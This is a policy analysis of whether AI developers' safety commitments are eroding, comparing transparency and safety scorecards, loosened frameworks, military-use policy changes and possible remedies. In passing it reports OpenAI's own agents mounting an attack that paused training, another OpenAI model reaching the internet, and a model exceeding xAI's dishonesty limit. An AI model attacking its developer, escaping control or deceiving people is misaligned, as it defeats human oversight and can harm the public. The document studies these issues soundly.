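In 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024, they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, which could include facts the companies had not published before. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, so much of the 21-point rise came from the researchers' requests. The public did learn more, but the rise is weak evidence that developers had come to feel a stronger duty to disclose.

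For 2025, Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and added new ones, including on how companies acquire data and monitor their models. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Going by the published figures, the average would have been about 45 without those three, so they account for less than a third of the 17-point fall.

Comparing the same companies across both years removes the effect of newcomers, though not that of the new indicators. Wan and colleagues list six companies that lost points between 2024 and 2025:

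| Company | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

Changes of two to six points could easily come from the new indicators. The falls at Meta and Mistral are much harder to explain that way, although Mistral, like Anthropic, did not submit a report in 2025, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher.

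The most convincing evidence of a retreat is when a company stops publishing a fact it used to publish, because changes in a scorecard's indicators or list of companies can't explain that. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model and how much carbon this had emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, though it was still one of the three highest scorers.

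However, much of the index, including carbon emissions, has little to do with dangerous capabilities. Developers were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people used their models. They tended to disclose their evaluations of capabilities and risks, though often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. To judge whether developers still publish safety test results, an assessor needs the scores for the risk evaluation indicators, because the fall in the average is good evidence only about transparency in general.

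### Scoring documents and counting kept promises

Some scorecards exclude companies' conduct by design. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50 per cent if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 per cent if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm wording such as "will" scores higher than "may consider".

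Total scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best provision any company had written for each criterion would score 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall comes from companies lacking provisions that at least one other company has already written. The gap is widest in governance, where the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, while Anthropic scored 75 per cent.

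These scores are not a measure of erosion. They describe documents at one point in time, and they use a deliberately ambitious standard that no developer had ever met. SaferAI's earlier ratings in 2024 also covered system cards and research papers, so comparing them with the later scores would mix a change of evidence with any change in the companies. The researchers also scored whether a process was present and not whether it was any good. A developer could earn high marks for a clear threshold that it had set far too high. (SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study discloses this.)

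Different scorecards can rank the same companies in opposite orders. SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of conduct, gave Meta 5 and DeepMind 20. Meta had written more explicit commitments on threat scenarios and monitoring after release, while DeepMind had done more outside its framework. An assessor should use SaferAI's comparison for the "written rules" row of the indicator sheet, not the conduct row.

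A simpler test is to count how many companies did what they promised. Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments, including all twelve whose frameworks SaferAI scored. The study lists 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as signatories that had not published a framework. IBM and Samsung appear in neither group. By this count, 60 per cent of signatories kept the promise to publish.

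That count doesn't measure what the frameworks contain, so Cohere gets the same credit for its framework as Anthropic. But it does separate companies that broke a promise to publish a framework from companies that never made one, which the Safety Index grades do not. In the Summer 2026 edition of the index, Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all lacked a framework. Mistral and Z.ai had promised one at Seoul and were well over a year late, whereas DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed the Seoul commitments. Yet Z.ai and Alibaba both received a D− for safety frameworks, and Mistral and DeepSeek both received an F.

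*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the public disclosures of sixteen companies against the 2023 White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was just over half. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

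A zero for security means the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise. The company might have excellent security and good reasons not to describe it. The result is more worrying as a finding about accountability, because a company can easily abandon a promise unnoticed when outsiders can't check it. Two of the study's researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the Transparency Index. Both projects give higher scores for disclosure, so low scores on both shouldn't count as two independent signs of bad conduct.

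### Worse conduct or a higher bar

A developer's grade can fall because it does less, or because doing the same is no longer enough. The second is likely in the Safety Index's risk assessment grades, which depend on how well a company controls serious harms as well as how thoroughly it tests. A B requires a company to control these harms well, and a C requires it to control most of them. If a developer runs the same tests on a much more dangerous model, with the same safeguards, its grade could reasonably drop.

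The reviewers may also have become stricter about independence. For the Summer edition, the institute asked companies to describe each outside tester's financial, governance and commercial ties to the company, and gave reviewers a summary of new American state laws. Reviewers criticised developers for paying their testers. Google DeepMind had used the same three testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so criticism of their pay would not show that its conduct had worsened.

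An assessor can separate the two explanations by comparing what a developer did on one practice for successive models. One such practice is running controlled trials of human uplift, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Anthropic ran these trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI has reported no randomised trial since GPT-5. Those are reductions in testing, whatever standard the reviewers applied. They may still be defensible, since Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 less capable than its Mythos Preview model, and trials with human participants are slow and expensive.

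If the practice stayed the same but the grade fell, the assessor should leave the conduct score unchanged and note that the practice may no longer be adequate. That is a serious safety finding, but not evidence that the norm has weakened. The norm could even be stronger, if reviewers expect more of developers than they did a year earlier.

The institute could remove much of the doubt by asking the six reviewers who served on both panels to regrade a sample of the Winter evidence alongside the Summer evidence, without telling them which was which. If they graded the Winter evidence lower than the panel did in 2025, that would mean the grading had become stricter.

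## Telling erosion from revision, and what causes each

A developer that loosens a safety commitment may be abandoning it, correcting a rule that worked badly, or putting a different safeguard in its place. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening when a developer doesn't explain its changes, and that this may matter most near a high-stakes release. An assessor can narrow the possibilities by asking four questions about each change:

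- Does the developer cite new evidence, such as a test result or an incident, that the old rule was mistaken?
- Does it add something equally binding?
- Did the change come shortly before a release that the old rule would have blocked?
- Did the developer announce the change and its direction?

The table applies these questions to four loosened commitments.

| Change | New safety evidence | Equally binding replacement | Timing | Announced | Likely reading |
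|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | No; it cited competition | No | No blocked release known | Yes, at length | Erosion of the duty to stop alone |
| Google DeepMind removes the "2x" figure from a research threshold, September 2025 | None known | No | No blocked release known | Only as "sharpened" definitions | Probably erosion |
| xAI replaces its numerical limit on dishonesty, June 2026 | No explanation published | No | Ten months after releasing a model that scored above the limit | No | Probably erosion |
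| Meta changes its response to "high" risk from no release to release with mitigations, April 2026 | None known | Largely | No blocked release known | Yes | Probably replacement |

An assessor can check whether a new rule replaces the old one by imagining the same dangerous model under each. Meta's new rule would still hold back a model whose risk stayed high after mitigation. The public would learn more about such a model from Anthropic's roadmap and risk reports, but these wouldn't stop the company from training it.

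Whether a company announces a change is the least useful of the four signs, because it can abandon a promise openly or correct a harmless mistake without mentioning it. Timing could be the most damaging sign, but outsiders seldom know what a company's internal tests had shown when it changed the rule. Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, about seven months before it released Claude Opus 4 without the detailed warning-sign tests it had once promised. The coming release may have caused the change, but the gap is too long to show that it did.

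Policy revisions also often fall close to model releases by coincidence. If five developers each released four frontier models a year, and all the releases were evenly spaced, there would be a release about every 18 days, and every policy revision would fall within about nine days of one. An assessor should therefore look for a specific model that the old rule would have stopped.

A longer record allows a better test. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, suggest placing many revisions on a timeline with safety incidents and competitive events. Revisions should follow new safety information if developers are learning, and competitive events if standards are drifting. Drift should also make clauses about competitors more entrenched.

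### Four explanations and their predictions

An assessor who finds that a norm is eroding still needs to know why, because different causes need different remedies. The first three explanations below are causes of erosion, and the fourth is the innocent alternative.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation of deviance | Standards loosen after uneventful releases, and staff sincerely believe the risk is low | Developers tighten their rules without an incident |
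| Decoupling | Safety documents grow while practice shrinks, and additions get more publicity than removals | Practice improves along with the documents |
| Conditional cooperation | Developers loosen promises after rivals do, and offer to comply if others will | A developer keeps a costly promise alone |
| Learning | Rules change in either direction after new safety information | Rules loosen mainly after competitive events |

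### How a shortcut becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. For years, engineers had documented erosion in the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe flight made the erosion look more acceptable and the next approval easier. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that freezing weather could make the seals fail. NASA had once required proof that a flight was safe, but by then the people urging caution had to prove that it was unsafe. The managers who overruled the engineers believed the launch was safe.

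Barkett and colleagues identify four conditions that lead to this kind of drift: commercial or political pressure to deliver, false reassurance from earlier successes, divisions within an organisation that keep warnings from reaching decision-makers, and overseers who become too close to those they oversee. They find a version of each in AI development. Their example of weak oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after a certification process in which Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the regulator. AI developers likewise write and run most of the tests that are supposed to restrain them.

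Some evidence from model testing fits this explanation. Testers complain of having less time, and developers have released many models without a catastrophe that might have made them allow more time. METR's shortened test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also shows how drift could happen without anyone behaving badly. The shortcut was sensible for one release, but if testers compared each new model only with the last, small increases in risk could add up to a large one that no single test was designed to catch.

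Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy and do not measure drift at any AI company. They acknowledge that "consistency is not proof" and that resignations and revised policies are also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can't show how often the same conditions end harmlessly. They cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in all five industries it covered, but researchers who apply Vaughan's concept probably choose cases where they expect it to fit.

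Anthropic's November delay is evidence against simple normalisation, because the company raised its standards without an incident of its own forcing it to. OpenAI's summer pause is less informative, because an attack by its own agents had just interrupted the run of uneventful releases.

### When documents and practice separate

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly to look legitimate, while their daily work may follow other rules. They called this decoupling. An AI developer, for example, could publish a longer framework each year while its staff spent less time on testing. The framework would reassure outsiders but have little effect on the developer's decisions.

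Zhu argues that decoupling explains the excess of silent weakenings better than Vaughan's account of divisions within organisations does. But that excess nearly disappears on Zhu's lenient measure, so it is only modest support for the argument.

If decoupling is happening, practice should also shrink, and the evidence for that is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI have run fewer trials of how much their models help people with dangerous tasks, but both gave some outside evaluators deeper access in 2026. A company can neglect one practice while improving another, so an assessor should look for decoupling in each norm separately.

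The US Defense Department is a clearer example of a gap between principles and practice. In 2021 it issued a memo with six tenets for the responsible use of AI. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

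The survey shows a gap but not erosion, because there is no earlier survey to compare it with and some projects were still at an early stage. The department has more than 300 AI projects, so ten of them can't establish how common the gap is.

### Promises that depend on other people's promises

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm only if they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others expect them to. So someone who still thinks a norm is right may stop following it after seeing others stop.

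Several developers have written this kind of condition into their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that DeepMind assesses some capabilities against "widely available" models. One of Meta's thresholds applied only if a model "would uniquely enable" a particular threat. Anthropic had a clause about competitors' safeguards even before it dropped the pause pledge. When one developer lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful developers if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

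A hypothetical example shows how quickly a promise can collapse under these conditions. Six developers, A to F, all keep the same promise. A will keep it only if at least five others do, B needs four others, C three, D two and E one. F would keep it whatever the others did, but abandons it because a new owner orders it to.

| Order of leaving | Developer | Others it needs | Others still complying |
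|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | A | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | B | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | C | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | D | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | E | 1 | 0 |

F's departure has led the other five to abandon the promise, although none of them changed its conditions for keeping it. Now suppose B needs only two others to comply instead of four. F leaves and A follows, as before, but B, C, D and E can each still see three others complying. That is enough for all of them, so these four keep the promise.

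Before F left, both groups had perfect compliance, and their average requirements were close, at 2.5 other developers in one and about 2.2 in the other. An assessor who measured only compliance or average commitment would have had little warning that one group was so much more fragile. The assessor would learn more by asking each developer what it would do if a particular rival stopped complying. The example treats every developer as equally important, but a real company probably cares most about rivals close to the frontier.

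Conditional cooperation fits the history of the pause pledge well, since OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all loosened their promises within a year, with reference to competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that the calls for a pause in the first half of 2026 were also conditional. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind's chief executive all said they supported a pause, but only if several companies, including American and Chinese ones, stopped together under identical terms that they could verify. None offered to go first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger or end a pause. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work on their own, which suggests the condition applied mainly to long or general pauses.

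Conditional cooperation and normalisation both predict that standards will loosen under competition, so the timing alone can't distinguish them. What developers say about danger is a better clue. People who have normalised a risk believe it is low, but by late 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were describing the risks as serious and asking for shared limits, which fits conditional cooperation better. These statements aren't conclusive, because talking about safety is part of some companies' commercial identity, as Barkett and colleagues observe.

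### Signs of learning

OpenAI's rule that staff should pause a run within 30 minutes unless they can dismiss an alarm is a good example of learning, because it followed an attack by the company's own agents and added a specific duty. DeepMind's move to version 3.1 of its framework also fits, since it strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened and extended coverage of misalignment and internal deployment.

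Learning can also justify looser rules, if tests show that a threshold was too low or a precaution useless. Zhu notes that no theory predicts equal numbers of strengthenings and weakenings, so the 75 per cent share of weakenings doesn't by itself rule out learning. The first frameworks could have contained many promises that proved impractical. But a developer that has learned this should be able to say what it learned. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, the largest case, it mainly cited other developers' behaviour.

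Different explanations fit different parts of the record. Conditional cooperation best explains the retreat from stopping unilaterally. Normalisation is a plausible but unproven explanation for shorter tests, and decoupling explains some of the silence about weaker wording. The new monitoring rules look most like learning.

### The earlier ban on military use

Several of the same companies did abandon another norm between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic had all restricted military use of their models, and all four now supply or seek defence customers. The Future of Life Institute's record of their policies and contracts shows how one norm among AI developers gave way.

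| Developer | Earlier rule | Main change | Limits it kept or added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" uses | Removed those words in January 2024 | No mass domestic surveillance, directing of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions |
| Meta | No military use of its Llama models | Exception for the US government, its contractors and four allies in November 2024 | Countries must use the models in accordance with international law |
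| Anthropic | Ban on military applications | Partnership to supply US defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024 | No mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons |
| Google | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Removed that section of its principles in February 2025 | No domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control" |

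The four changes took about thirteen months. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies may not have been imitating one another, even though the sequence looks like a cascade, because the same customer was offering all of them money. Google cited a "complex geopolitical landscape" and argued that democracies should lead in AI. xAI and the French company Mistral don't belong in the table because they pursued defence work without first giving up a ban.

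By the four signs above, most of this was erosion of the original ban. Google cited geopolitics, not new evidence that military AI was safe. The remaining limits cover much less than the old rules did. OpenAI removed its ban quietly and began working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity tools early the same year.

Staff objections also lost much of their effect. In 2018, between 3,100 and 4,600 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. At least a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract expire. In April 2026, about 600 employees urged the company not to deepen its Pentagon partnerships, and reports of a deal to use its Gemini models on classified networks followed within days. *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) relays BBC interviews with two people who resigned from DeepMind.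 One, Andreas Kirsch, said Google's oversight was not sufficient for using AI responsibly in classified settings.

The smaller number of signatures doesn't prove that fewer employees disapproved. Google had dismissed more than 50 people in 2024 after protests over a contract with Israel, so signing may have felt riskier. Google also had less to lose in 2018, when the Maven contract was worth under $10 million.

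Anthropic suffered the most for keeping its limits. In February 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand for a contract allowing "any lawful use", and two days later OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a California court ruled in August that one form of the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another form by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, supported by the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek (2026), *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). By 18 November the government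 had urged the court to refuse (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

OpenAI's quick deal shows how a rival can replace a company that holds out. But public criticism then led OpenAI to add a ban on domestic surveillance to its agreement. In July it published the three limits in the table (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and said it supported legislation on the riskiest military uses. Anthropic's refusal may have helped establish a narrower norm that OpenAI could adopt without giving up its contract.

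The Pentagon, as the customer, wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). The request doesn't show what OpenAI delivered.

Even the limits that survived may restrain less than their wording suggests. Journalists asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use didn't violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A company that can't find out how a customer uses its model can't reliably tell when the customer breaks its rules.

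The pause pledge has not weakened as much as the ban on military work. Google and Meta rejected that ban's validity when they came to present defence work as something a responsible company should do. Anthropic and OpenAI still describe slowing down as desirable and have done some of it. An assessor should watch for developers that start to call restraint irresponsible, because that would bring the pause norm much closer to being rejected, as the military ban was.

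### What could reverse erosion

Accidents have only sometimes led organizations to restore standards. The first 737 MAX crash was in October 2018, and a second involving the same software followed five months later. OpenAI responded faster to the Hugging Face attack, pausing some training and tightening its monitoring within weeks. But another OpenAI model reached the internet in September, so the first corrections were incomplete.

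Barkett and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on learning from accidents. After the Challenger disaster, investigators could establish what happened and NASA could build safer procedures, but a severe AI failure might be impossible to recover from or too obscure to explain. Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting of near misses and an independent investigator modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which publishes its findings in full. These measures would let companies learn from smaller incidents, though no AI version exists yet to show how well they work.

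Laws can stop a developer from dropping a duty when its rivals do. So far, there is better evidence that laws get developers to produce documents than that they make those documents good. California requires developers to justify changes, but silent revisions have not visibly fallen as a result. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year, attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days. Zhu points out that the office can therefore already calculate each signatory's silent revision rate.

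If normalisation is the problem, more paperwork may not help, because an organisation can drift towards unsafe practices while following every procedure. Barkett and colleagues recommend letting safety staff delay a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. Governments can also weaken a norm, as the Pentagon did when it penalised Anthropic for keeping limits on military use of its models.

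Verified reciprocity, in which each developer restrains itself because it can confirm that others are doing the same, directly addresses conditional cooperation. The collapse in the illustrative example can also run in reverse. If F starts keeping the promise again, E returns, then D, C, B and A, but only if the others can see that F has returned. A false rumour that F had left could start the collapse again.

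Evidence that this would work among real developers is thin. When Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, Altman quickly promised to match it, which suggests that a public first move can attract a response. OpenAI then gave its evaluators less access than Anthropic gave METR, and the two promises would have looked alike without outside descriptions of the terms. METR now has access at both companies, so it could in principle confirm to each that the other had stopped a particular run without revealing either's secrets. For that to support a joint pause, the companies would first have to agree on which work had to stop and what METR could report.
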